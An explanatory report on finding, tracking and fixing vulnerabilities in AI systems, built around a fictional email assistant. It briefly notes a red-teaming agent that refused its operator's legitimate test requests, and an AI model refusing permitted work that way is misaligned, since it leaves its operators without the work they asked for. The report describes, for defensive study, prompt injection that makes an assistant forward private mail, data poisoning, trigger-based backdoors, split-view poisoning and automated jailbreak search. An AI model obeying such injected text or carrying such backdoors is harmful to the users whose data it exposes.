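# Vulnerability management for AI models and their data: finding, tracking and fixing vulnerabilities, and verifying the fixes

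## What counts as a vulnerability in an AI system

Vulnerability management is the routine by which an organisation finds security weaknesses in the systems it builds or runs, decides which matter, fixes them and confirms that the fixes worked. Security teams developed it for ordinary software, where a fault is usually in identifiable code and can be removed with a patch, a corrected version of that code. AI systems contain a lot of ordinary software, and the routine works much the same way on that part. But they also contain a model, which is a large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to fit example data. Engineers cannot fix a fault in the weights by correcting a line of code.

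CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of newly found vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. Causes can include software defects, configuration choices, design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems and changes in the environment. CERT/CC also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. For example, Windows 10 may have a vulnerability that a particular Windows 10 server does not, because the attack needs a setting that the server lacks.

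Whether a flaw in an AI system counts as a vulnerability depends partly on where the system is used. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), a thought experiment about extending software practice to machine learning, points out that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before aeroplanes were invented. Similarly, machine-learning systems had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars. The same weights can therefore be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

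A weakness type is more general than a vulnerability. MITRE's *New to CWE* introduces the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of mistakes that recur across products, such as writing a password directly into source code. The separate Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns public identifiers to individual vulnerabilities in specific products. For example, buffer overflow is a weakness type, and CVE-2018-10055 is a vulnerability of that type in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

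Few weakness types are peculiar to AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, from April 2026, picks out 17 of the 944 types then on the list, and 13 of those 17 are familiar from software that contains no AI at all. The remaining four are:

- failing to handle inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system;
- failing to check what a generative model produces;
- building prompts in such a way that a language model cannot tell outside text from the developer's directives;
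- running a model with settings that yield too many erroneous outputs.

MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from common software mistakes, and that it is still hard to distinguish attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) finds no widely accepted standard for categorising AI weaknesses.

Most definitions of vulnerability involve an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), for instance, describes a weakness that a malicious actor could exploit to cause harm. People who collect reports about AI need a broader term. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "flaw" for conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of any policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, with or without malicious intent. An assistant that invents the date of a meeting has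 a flaw. A flaw that lets a stranger make the assistant reveal its owner's calendar is also a vulnerability.

Remediation removes a vulnerability, either by patching the system or by retiring it. Mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Spring and colleagues give the example of keeping a file-sharing service with a known vulnerability off the internet and on a trusted local network. The vulnerability remains, but far fewer people can attack the service.

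### The six services

Spring and colleagues take their account of the routine from the incident-response community. FIRST's *CSIRT Services Framework v2.0*, the work of an international forum of security response teams, divides vulnerability management into six services:

- Discovery: learning of a new vulnerability through deliberate research, from public sources or while investigating an attack.
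- Report intake: receiving reports from outsiders, acknowledging them and making a first check.
- Analysis: establishing the impact and the root cause, and developing a remediation or a mitigation.
- Coordination: exchanging information with the finder, the vendor and anyone else who can help with a fix, and agreeing on when to publish.
- Disclosure: informing the people at risk so that they can act.
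- Response: finding which deployed systems have the vulnerability and applying the fix to them.

"Vulnerability management" often means only the last of these, scanning for known problems and patching them, and CERT/CC uses the phrase in that narrow sense. FIRST's wider sense suits AI better, because much of the difficulty lies in analysing a vulnerability and developing any fix at all. FIRST also expects few teams to offer all six services, so someone has to decide who does what. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of practitioners and found that uncertainty about responsibility was among the most persistent problems in ordinary software. Responsibility may be harder to settle for an AI product, because one organisation may have trained the model, while another adapted it and a third runs it.

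### Where faults enter during a system's life

Suppose a fictional company, Dunmere, sells an email assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises threads, drafts replies and sends mail. Dunmere started with an open-weight language model, meaning one whose weights others can download and run, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on documents about business correspondence. Most customers use Dunmere's servers, but a few large ones run a copy on their own. The product has three vulnerabilities, which were introduced at different stages of its life.

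According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 of CWE, released in October 2026, lets entries refer to phases specific to AI, because the traditional software phases do not always fit.

Vulnerabilities can enter an AI system during data collection. Dunmere gathered its documents from public web pages. An outsider guessed which pages it would use and added several dozen documents to them. Each document pairs an odd phrase in the footer of an invoice with a summary that describes the invoice as already approved. Planting examples in training data so that the trained model misbehaves is called data poisoning. Collected data may also contain passwords or private letters, which a model can memorise and later repeat.

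Training can produce vulnerabilities that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) defines a "natural" vulnerability as a feature of the input that can be altered in a specific way to change the model's answer without changing the true answer. In its example, a model is trained to identify facilities in aerial photographs. If soccer fields are more common in the training pictures of schoolyards than in those of military installations, the model learns the association and will probably label an installation with a soccer field as a schoolyard.

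Fine-tuning somebody else's model carries over its flaws, including any that an attacker introduced. The draft European standard *prEN 18282* treats the poisoning of pre-trained components as a threat alongside the poisoning of training data. Fine-tuning can also weaken the first developer's protections. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines this loss of safety in small models on Hugging Face, where organisations can adopt fine-tuned models without repeating the original safety training. Because it uses publicly documented models rather than a random sample, it is better evidence that the loss occurs than of how often it occurs. At Dunmere, fine-tuning is also when the planted documents take effect. The model now has a backdoor, a learned misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, here the odd phrase.

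Packaging means saving the weights in a file with whatever a program needs to load them. Dunmere's loader accepts a file format that can contain code as well as numbers, and it rebuilds the contents without checking them. Anyone who can get the loader to open a malicious file can run code on Dunmere's server. CWE lists this old mistake as deserialization of untrusted data, and it would be just as serious if the model in the file had no flaws.

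At deployment, Dunmere connected the model to inboxes, address books and a function that sends mail. Vulnerabilities here often involve permissions. MITRE's AI list includes missing authorisation checks and components that run with more privileges than their tasks require.

Once in operation, the assistant reads text from strangers. One of them sends a customer an email containing invisible text that orders the assistant to forward the week's mail to an outside address. When the customer asks for a summary of the inbox, the model processes the hidden order along with everything else, and the assistant forwards the mail. This is prompt injection, in which a model reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. Attackers can also target the systems that monitor a model in operation. Spring and colleagues describe an adversary who tampers with benchmark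 data so that a healthy model appears to be getting worse, and its owner wastes time and money on retraining.

Retiring a system completely fixes the vulnerability for whoever switches it off, but doesn't affect copies elsewhere. If Dunmere shut down its service, customers with copies on their own servers would still have the backdoor. Models can stay in circulation for years. When Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020, trained versions of the object detector YOLOv2 had been available since 2016.

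### Four places where a vulnerability can sit

Knowing the stage at which a fault entered helps with prevention, but repair depends more on where the fault is now: in software, in data, in learned weights, or in the way a deployed system connects a model to tools and untrusted content.

Dunmere's loader and the TensorFlow buffer overflow are both software problems. Spring and colleagues think existing practice can handle such cases without difficulty.

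The planted documents began as a vulnerability in Dunmere's data, but the current model has learned from them, so its weights now need repair too. Deleting the documents protects the next model trained on the collection but does not fix the current one. Some ways of classifying vulnerabilities obscure this. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) divides them among data, software, storage, system and network, and puts backdoors under data. A company using that scheme could clean its documents and think the job was finished.

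Public vulnerability records occasionally include flaws in a model's weights. Spring and colleagues cite CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID. Apple said it had fixed the vulnerability by improving its machine-learning models, but it released no details of what it changed.

The mail leak arises from the connections between the system's parts. It can happen only when the same model has access to private mail, a means of sending and a stranger's text. The model contributes by processing instructions and ordinary content as one stream. According to the CWE entry on prompt injection, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a model often cannot distinguish malicious language in its prompt from the rest.

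Real products have had the same problem. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a public vulnerability database, records that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of private issues from GitLab, a software development platform. The page's 2026 listing includes a related vulnerability in Eclipse Theia, a framework for building programming tools. Theia automatically loaded prompt files from any project a user opened, and these files could override the AI agent's own instructions. Both records name the first release that is no longer affected, as they would for a conventional bug.

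Experts disagree about how much of the problem lies in models themselves. A working group reporting to the CVE Board holds that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, goes further and places the vulnerability in the AI system and never in the model. This view affects record-keeping, since NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against giving models CVE identifiers at all. The view fits the loader and the mail leak well but the backdoor badly. The damage from a false "approved" depends on what the customer's accounts department does next, but the misbehaviour is in the weights and is present in every copy of them.

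### How a learned fault differs from a fault in code

Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt pattern that researchers designed to hide its wearer from two widely used object detectors. An analyst would normally look for the root cause of a reported vulnerability, but they write that in this case nobody knows which lines of code to change or what algorithm to use instead. The responses they suggest are to make people wear a uniform or to switch to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. Requiring a uniform is a mitigation that leaves the detector as vulnerable as before. Switching to infrared replaces the detector with a different one, trained on different data, rather than repairing it.

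A learned fault may also appear only some of the time, whereas the loader will run a crafted file's code whenever the conditions are right. Dunmere's assistant might obey the hidden order in three emails out of ten, and a tester who tried it once could easily see nothing. The part of the CWE entry on prompt injection reproduced in GCVE's *CWE 1427* therefore advises running the same test case several times, and how many times is a statistical question. The security policy is also less clear-cut. Spring and colleagues suggest that for a classifier the policy might be an acceptable error rate, which an attacker violates by feeding in inputs that would otherwise be rare. They concede that security analysts find such policies difficult to reason about.

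Repairing a model can also cause new problems. Software patches carry the same risk, but an engineer can trace which parts of a program call the changed function. The weights a model uses to handle invoices also affect everything else it does, and nobody can trace those effects in a comparable way. This is how fine-tuning a model for an unrelated task can accidentally remove safety behaviour. Retraining Dunmere's model to ignore the odd phrase could likewise make it worse at summarising contracts or more likely to obey hidden instructions. The CWE entry therefore calls for new tests every time the weights change.

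Finally, the fault can pass to other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it starts from another model's weights and is then trained further, compressed or merged with other models; sharing an architecture or code is not enough. A model trained on another model's outputs is a derivative in a looser sense, since behaviour can also pass that way. *One Leak Away* (2025) finds that fine-tuned language models inherit their parent's susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. An attacker who has the parent can therefore prepare attacks on its descendants, including models that nobody has deployed yet. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites research in which hostile prompts tuned on a parent worked better on its fine-tuned children than prompts tuned on unrelated models.

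Recorded inheritance of vulnerabilities between models is modest so far. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable. Only 136 of them had served as the base for other models. Those 136 had 419 derivatives in total, 50 of which came from a single model. Of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, only 57 (1.5%) had a parent that was also flagged. These figures are probably too low, because naming a parent on Hugging Face is voluntary and unverified.

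Models do not automatically inherit flaws from their base, either. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied the tendency of models to abandon an answer under pressure from the user, which is a flaw but not in itself a security vulnerability. Models that shared a base but had different later training gave way on different questions. A model's own late checkpoint predicted most of where the finished model would give way, a sibling from the same base predicted far less, and the base predicted least. The exception was a group of five models trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone, without the usual intermediate stage of supervised examples. For these models, the base predicted between 0.33 and 0.94 of the pattern. A report against the model that Dunmere downloaded would therefore give the company good reason to test its own version, but Dunmere could not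 predict the test's findings from the report.

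## Finding poisoned training data, memorised secrets and hidden backdoors

Dunmere can look for the attack on its email assistant by checking the documents before training on them, or by examining the trained weights for what the model learned. Checking the documents takes less work, because a poisoned document found before training only has to be deleted.

### Checking data before training

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published advice on these checks jointly with security agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand. The agencies begin with provenance, a record of where each item came from and what has happened to it since. They recommend an append-only ledger, in which people can add entries but not alter old ones. Whoever changes the data should sign the new version cryptographically, so that others can verify who made the change. Each file should also have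 a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if anyone alters even one character.

Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist largely of web addresses, such as LAION-2B and COYO-700M. Developers who use these lists download the images from the original sites. Some of those sites' domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later developers download from it. The agencies call this split-view poisoning. They estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M. To prevent it, the curator publishes a hash of each item when cataloguing it, and the developer discards any download that does not match.

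Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to correct it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They suggest capturing pages in random order, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

None of this would have protected Dunmere, because the attacker's documents were already on the web pages when Dunmere collected them. Matching hashes would only confirm that nobody had changed the documents since. Web crawls have no trusted original to compare with, and legitimate pages change all the time. The agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites. They also advise organisations not to use crawled data they cannot check properly, but developers of large language models can hardly follow that advice, since crawls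 supply most of their training text.

Other checks examine the content itself. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, and anomaly filters remove documents that differ statistically from the rest. Scanners for personal data search for patterns such as card numbers and access keys, while scanners for illegal images compare files with hashes of known material. Pattern matching will find a password in a standard format but will probably miss one spelled out in a sentence. The agencies describe filtering at web scale as best-effort and do not prescribe a method.

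### How many poisoned documents are enough

How good a filter has to be depends on how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. Researchers used to express this number as a percentage of the training data, which implied that poisoning a large model would take an unrealistic amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

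They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Larger models got more training text, normally about 20 tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or part of one. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

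The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training in models of every size, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

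Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. This undercuts one of the agencies' suggestions, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison.

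The figure of 250 has important limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and in its summary of the study, Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and low-stakes. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the experiments did not establish whether such a backdoor survives post-training, the later stages in which a developer turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

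Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to train them as agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor made an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a target's machine. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

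That dose was about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. The team also tried smaller doses with a different trigger, a rare character string. At the full dose, this backdoor worked on 20% of prompts in the run used for comparison. With 2,500 documents it worked on 1.4%, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The 1.4% figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison scored only 0.8%, so the relationship between dose and effect is unclear. Even so, 250 documents may be far too few to plant a backdoor that survives post-training and makes an agent act.

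The number may not be constant for simple behaviours either. *Homeopathic Learning*, a November 2026 study of fine-tuning, used a backdoor that makes a model answer in German when the prompt begins with the name Michael. For Qwen3-8B, 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough, but 400 were not. In another test, extra clean data weakened the effect of 500 poisoned examples once a training batch contained fewer than one of them on average. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the backdoor remained strong even among 400,000 clean ones. Adding clean data can therefore help when there are few poisoned examples, but a defender does not know how many there are.

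An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so through comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a public web crawl. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned ones, using saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. About 72% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page.

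An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. By the same figures, an attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300. The filters did little to stop poison in particular, since 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed, which was not significantly different from the rate for poisoned pages.

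Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting documents with a language model, which some developers do to improve their data, removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Hu and colleagues' strongest poison was likewise ordinary prose, such as software notes stating that a certain path calls for a certain command. They varied the topic and style, which leaves little repeated or unusual text for deduplication and anomaly filters to detect.

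The two teams report different effects of model size. Hu and colleagues' attacks became more effective as models grew, whereas in Graf and colleagues' experiments the larger models kept less of the poison's effect after post-training. One team planted a command tied to a trigger, while the other planted a general preference for one company over another. Both teams tested only models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

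### What an audit by sampling can find

Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are hidden among 100 million, and an auditor reads a random sample of 100,000. The sample will contain 0.25 poisoned documents on average. The chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 22%.

So the auditor will see no poison about four times in five. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, the auditor would need to read about 1.2 million. At a minute each, that would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years for one person working full time. A clean sample of 100,000 rules out, at 95% confidence, only contamination above about 3,000 documents in the whole collection, 12 times the number that Souly and colleagues needed.

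An automatic filter can read every document, but if it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, someone has to review about 100,000 harmless documents to find the poisoned ones among them. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents would leave 25 of the 250, probably too few for the gibberish attack to work. However, an attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500, so that about 250 would get through.

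Sampling works much better on small datasets. Suppose Dunmere collected 20,000 business documents, of which 60 are poisoned. A random sample of 1,000 would contain three poisoned ones on average and would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The reviewer would still have to notice that a summary lists an invoice as approved when nothing on the invoice shows that it was. Good provenance records would then let Dunmere find everything else it took from the same pages.

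### Looking for backdoors in trained weights

Dunmere cannot inspect the training data for the base model it downloaded, so it has to look for evidence in that model's weights. Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to help. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on prompts without the trigger.

Early detection methods tried to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier with ten labels, a program can search for a small change to the input that pushes every picture towards one label, then repeat the search for the other nine. An unusually small change that works on every picture suggests a backdoor. This approach is harder to apply to language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Even 32,000 tokens allow about a billion two-token phrases, and the attacker's intended output may be any text.

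Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by exploiting memorisation. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, relies on the fact that backdoored models often memorise the examples that poisoned them. It has four steps:

- It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings.
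- It looks for strings that recur in those outputs, since the trigger is often among them.
- It scores the candidate strings by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to make the model largely ignore the rest of the prompt, become unusually certain of its next words and depart from its normal answer.
- It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

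The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and 5 of 6 trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a result from so small a sample is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. Someone scanning thousands of models on Hugging Face would need a much tighter estimate.

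Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two published in 2025. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's intended output from the way its tokens predict one another. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model adopts it, so its user must already know what the real backdoor does. The detection rates for the fixed-sentence backdoor were as follows:

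| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The new scanner's developers ran these comparisons themselves, and the rates they got for the two older methods are lower than those in the original papers. An independent comparison would be more convincing.

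Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner's limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and its developers have tried it only on text models. Dunmere's backdoor would be hard for it to detect, because the false "approved" appears inside summaries that otherwise differ from one email to the next.

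A trigger may also be a topic or situation, not a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise, not the full scanner, but it suggests that memorised examples may reveal little about such triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaning-based triggers using a model's internal activity and knowledge of what the backdoor does. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

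The largest of these tests, described in *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The paper assumes that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison. It tests three methods that search for a trigger by repeatedly adjusting the prompt to make the bad behaviour more likely. None of them found the planted trigger. They found general-purpose jailbreaks instead, which work whether or not a model has a backdoor.

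Hughes and colleagues did better with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and ranked them by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had added it to the candidates themselves, so the result shows that they could recognise a trigger once they tried it. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary but not every possible phrase.

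Their method also produced misleading successes. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the verdict from unsafe to safe, so the trigger's place at the top of the ranking meant little. The researchers could remove most of these false candidates by also measuring how each input affects the part of the model responsible for the behaviour. They also argue that a model is suspicious in itself if almost any odd string can jailbreak it. Dunmere might reasonably reject such a model without finding a trigger.

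A defender with clean models for comparison can look for backdoors in how fine-tuning changed the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a detector that does this initially flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained at a different learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. This approach would suit Dunmere's own fine-tuning, since Dunmere has the weights from before and after and could train clean models for reference. It would be less useful for the downloaded base model, because Dunmere has no earlier weights or clean reference models for it.

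Some detectors monitor a model in use for signs that an input has triggered a backdoor. Many services speed up a large model by letting a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign of a triggered backdoor. Short answers can cause false alarms because their acceptance rates are sometimes low anyway. The detector can also miss a backdoor that the draft model shares, because the large model will then accept the malicious tokens that the draft model proposes. It also can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

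### Testing for memorised text

The usual test for memorised text is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common form, in which the model receives 50 tokens and has to produce the next 50. A password is much shorter than 50 tokens, so Dunmere would have to adapt the test. It could search its documents for credentials, give the model the text before each one and check whether the model produces the credential.

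A single attempt is not enough to test for memorised text either. If a model reproduces a passage once in every hundred attempts, ten attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. A tester with access to the weights can instead calculate the probability that the model will continue a prompt with the exact passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used such probabilities to compare 14 models on 200 books. Memorisation varied widely across books and models, and Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised some entire books. A developer therefore cannot judge its own model from another model's results or from a handful of passages.

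A passage in a model's output does not always reveal where the model learned it. Some models in that study knew famous passages but little else from the same books, probably because other sources had quoted those passages. If Dunmere found a customer's private letter in its assistant's output, the letter might have come from Dunmere's own documents or from the base model's training data, and Dunmere can search only its own documents.

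Memorised text can also be extracted without access to the weights. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered text from four commercial models, two of which (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3) did not require a jailbreak. Outputs often followed the first chapter of a book closely and then diverged. The researchers mostly started from the opening of each book and ran their procedure once, and they note that extraction generally underestimates how much a model has memorised. If Dunmere's assistant fails to complete a password in such a test, a different prompt might still extract it.

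## Finding vulnerabilities in how a deployed model behaves

The mail leak starts with hidden instructions in a stranger's email, so clean training data and a backdoor scan would not have protected Dunmere from it. To find such a vulnerability, testers have to attack the working assistant and see what it does. This is called red teaming, after military exercises in which one team plays the enemy.

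### Human red teaming

A human red teamer starts with a harmful outcome, such as private mail reaching an outside address, and looks for an input that would cause it and that a real attacker could supply. After each failed attempt, the tester reads the response, guesses what went wrong and tries something else. OpenAI has hired outside testers for its major models since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

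*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include the participants' failed experiments, whereas a criminal could find one email that works and send it to thousands of people.

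Manual testing is slow, however. Google DeepMind's testers found their first successful injections against Gemini by hand, but they soon could not keep up, because new versions of the model arrived quickly and the same input did not always produce the same result (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*).

### The automated loop

Automated red teaming repeats the human tester's procedure many times:

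1. An operator sets a goal and specifies what the attacker may change, such as the body of one email.
2. A generator, usually a language model, proposes an attack.
3. The target runs with the attack in place, and the system records its answers and actions.
4. A judge decides whether the attack reached the goal. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for a certain phrase or action, or another language model.
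5. The generator varies the attempts that succeeded or came closest, and the loop starts again.

Free tools such as Microsoft's PyRIT, NVIDIA's Garak and Promptfoo supply ready-made attacks and judges, which an AI agent can now operate. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* (2026) describes an agent from the security firm Dreadnode that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. Llama Scout dates from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. The agent sometimes refused the operator's requests because its underlying model took them to be harmful.

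Many successful attacks may be variations of only a few. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities compared two attack tools on the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection, and the larger collection gave weaker protection. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller one.

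The test was small, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four set-ups. They think a tool that finds a working trick tends to reuse it in different words. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but one could pass its check by changing capital letters. Dunmere should therefore count distinct techniques as well as successes.

### What an attack success rate measures

Attack success rate does not always mean the share of attempts that succeed. Many studies use the same name for the share of goals that an attacker reaches at least once in several attempts. The two figures can be far apart. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

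1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts and a 98% chance in 392.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published comparison that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. The new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the most promising one, while the older method generated only one response per request. The figures therefore cannot show which method is better.

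Sampling settings also affect how often attacks succeed. One of them, temperature, controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word. Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of settings. The success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. More randomness gave a small chance of success to many requests that had practically none, and that chance adds up over 49 attempts.

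In another test, they sent plain harmful requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaking methods in an earlier study had a success rate of 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repetition alone can achieve much of a sophisticated attack's success rate.

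### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

Shi and colleagues assumed an attacker who can put text where Gemini will read it but does not know what the user has said. In each test, the conversation already contained an invented passport number, social security number or password-reset token. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contained the attack. The attack counted as successful only if Gemini called the function that sends an email or updates the calendar, with the private data in the right field, and not if it merely wrote out the function call as text.

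The team created 2,000 conversations for each combination of private data, text format and tool. They developed attacks on some of these and measured success on 500 others, so an attack had to work in conversations it had not been adjusted to. They used three main methods:

- Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) generates many versions of an attack and keeps those that bring Gemini's response closest to the desired function call.
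- Actor-Critic uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements, guided by how likely Gemini is to make the call.
- Beam Search adds random tokens to an attack and keeps those that make the call more likely.

A fourth method rewrote successful attacks into thousands of variants, mainly for use in training.

The first target was Gemini 2.0 Flash without any defences. In all 12 combinations, at least one method found an attack that worked in more than 70% of test conversations, and finding a highly successful attack cost less than $10. Small changes in the set-up could make a large difference. With the email tool, TAP obtained password-reset tokens in 100% of tests when the attack was plain text, but in 12.4% when it had to fit a structured data format.

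Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks of this kind, among its other data. The team searched for new attacks against the new model, with these results for passport numbers:

| Tool | Method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
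| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

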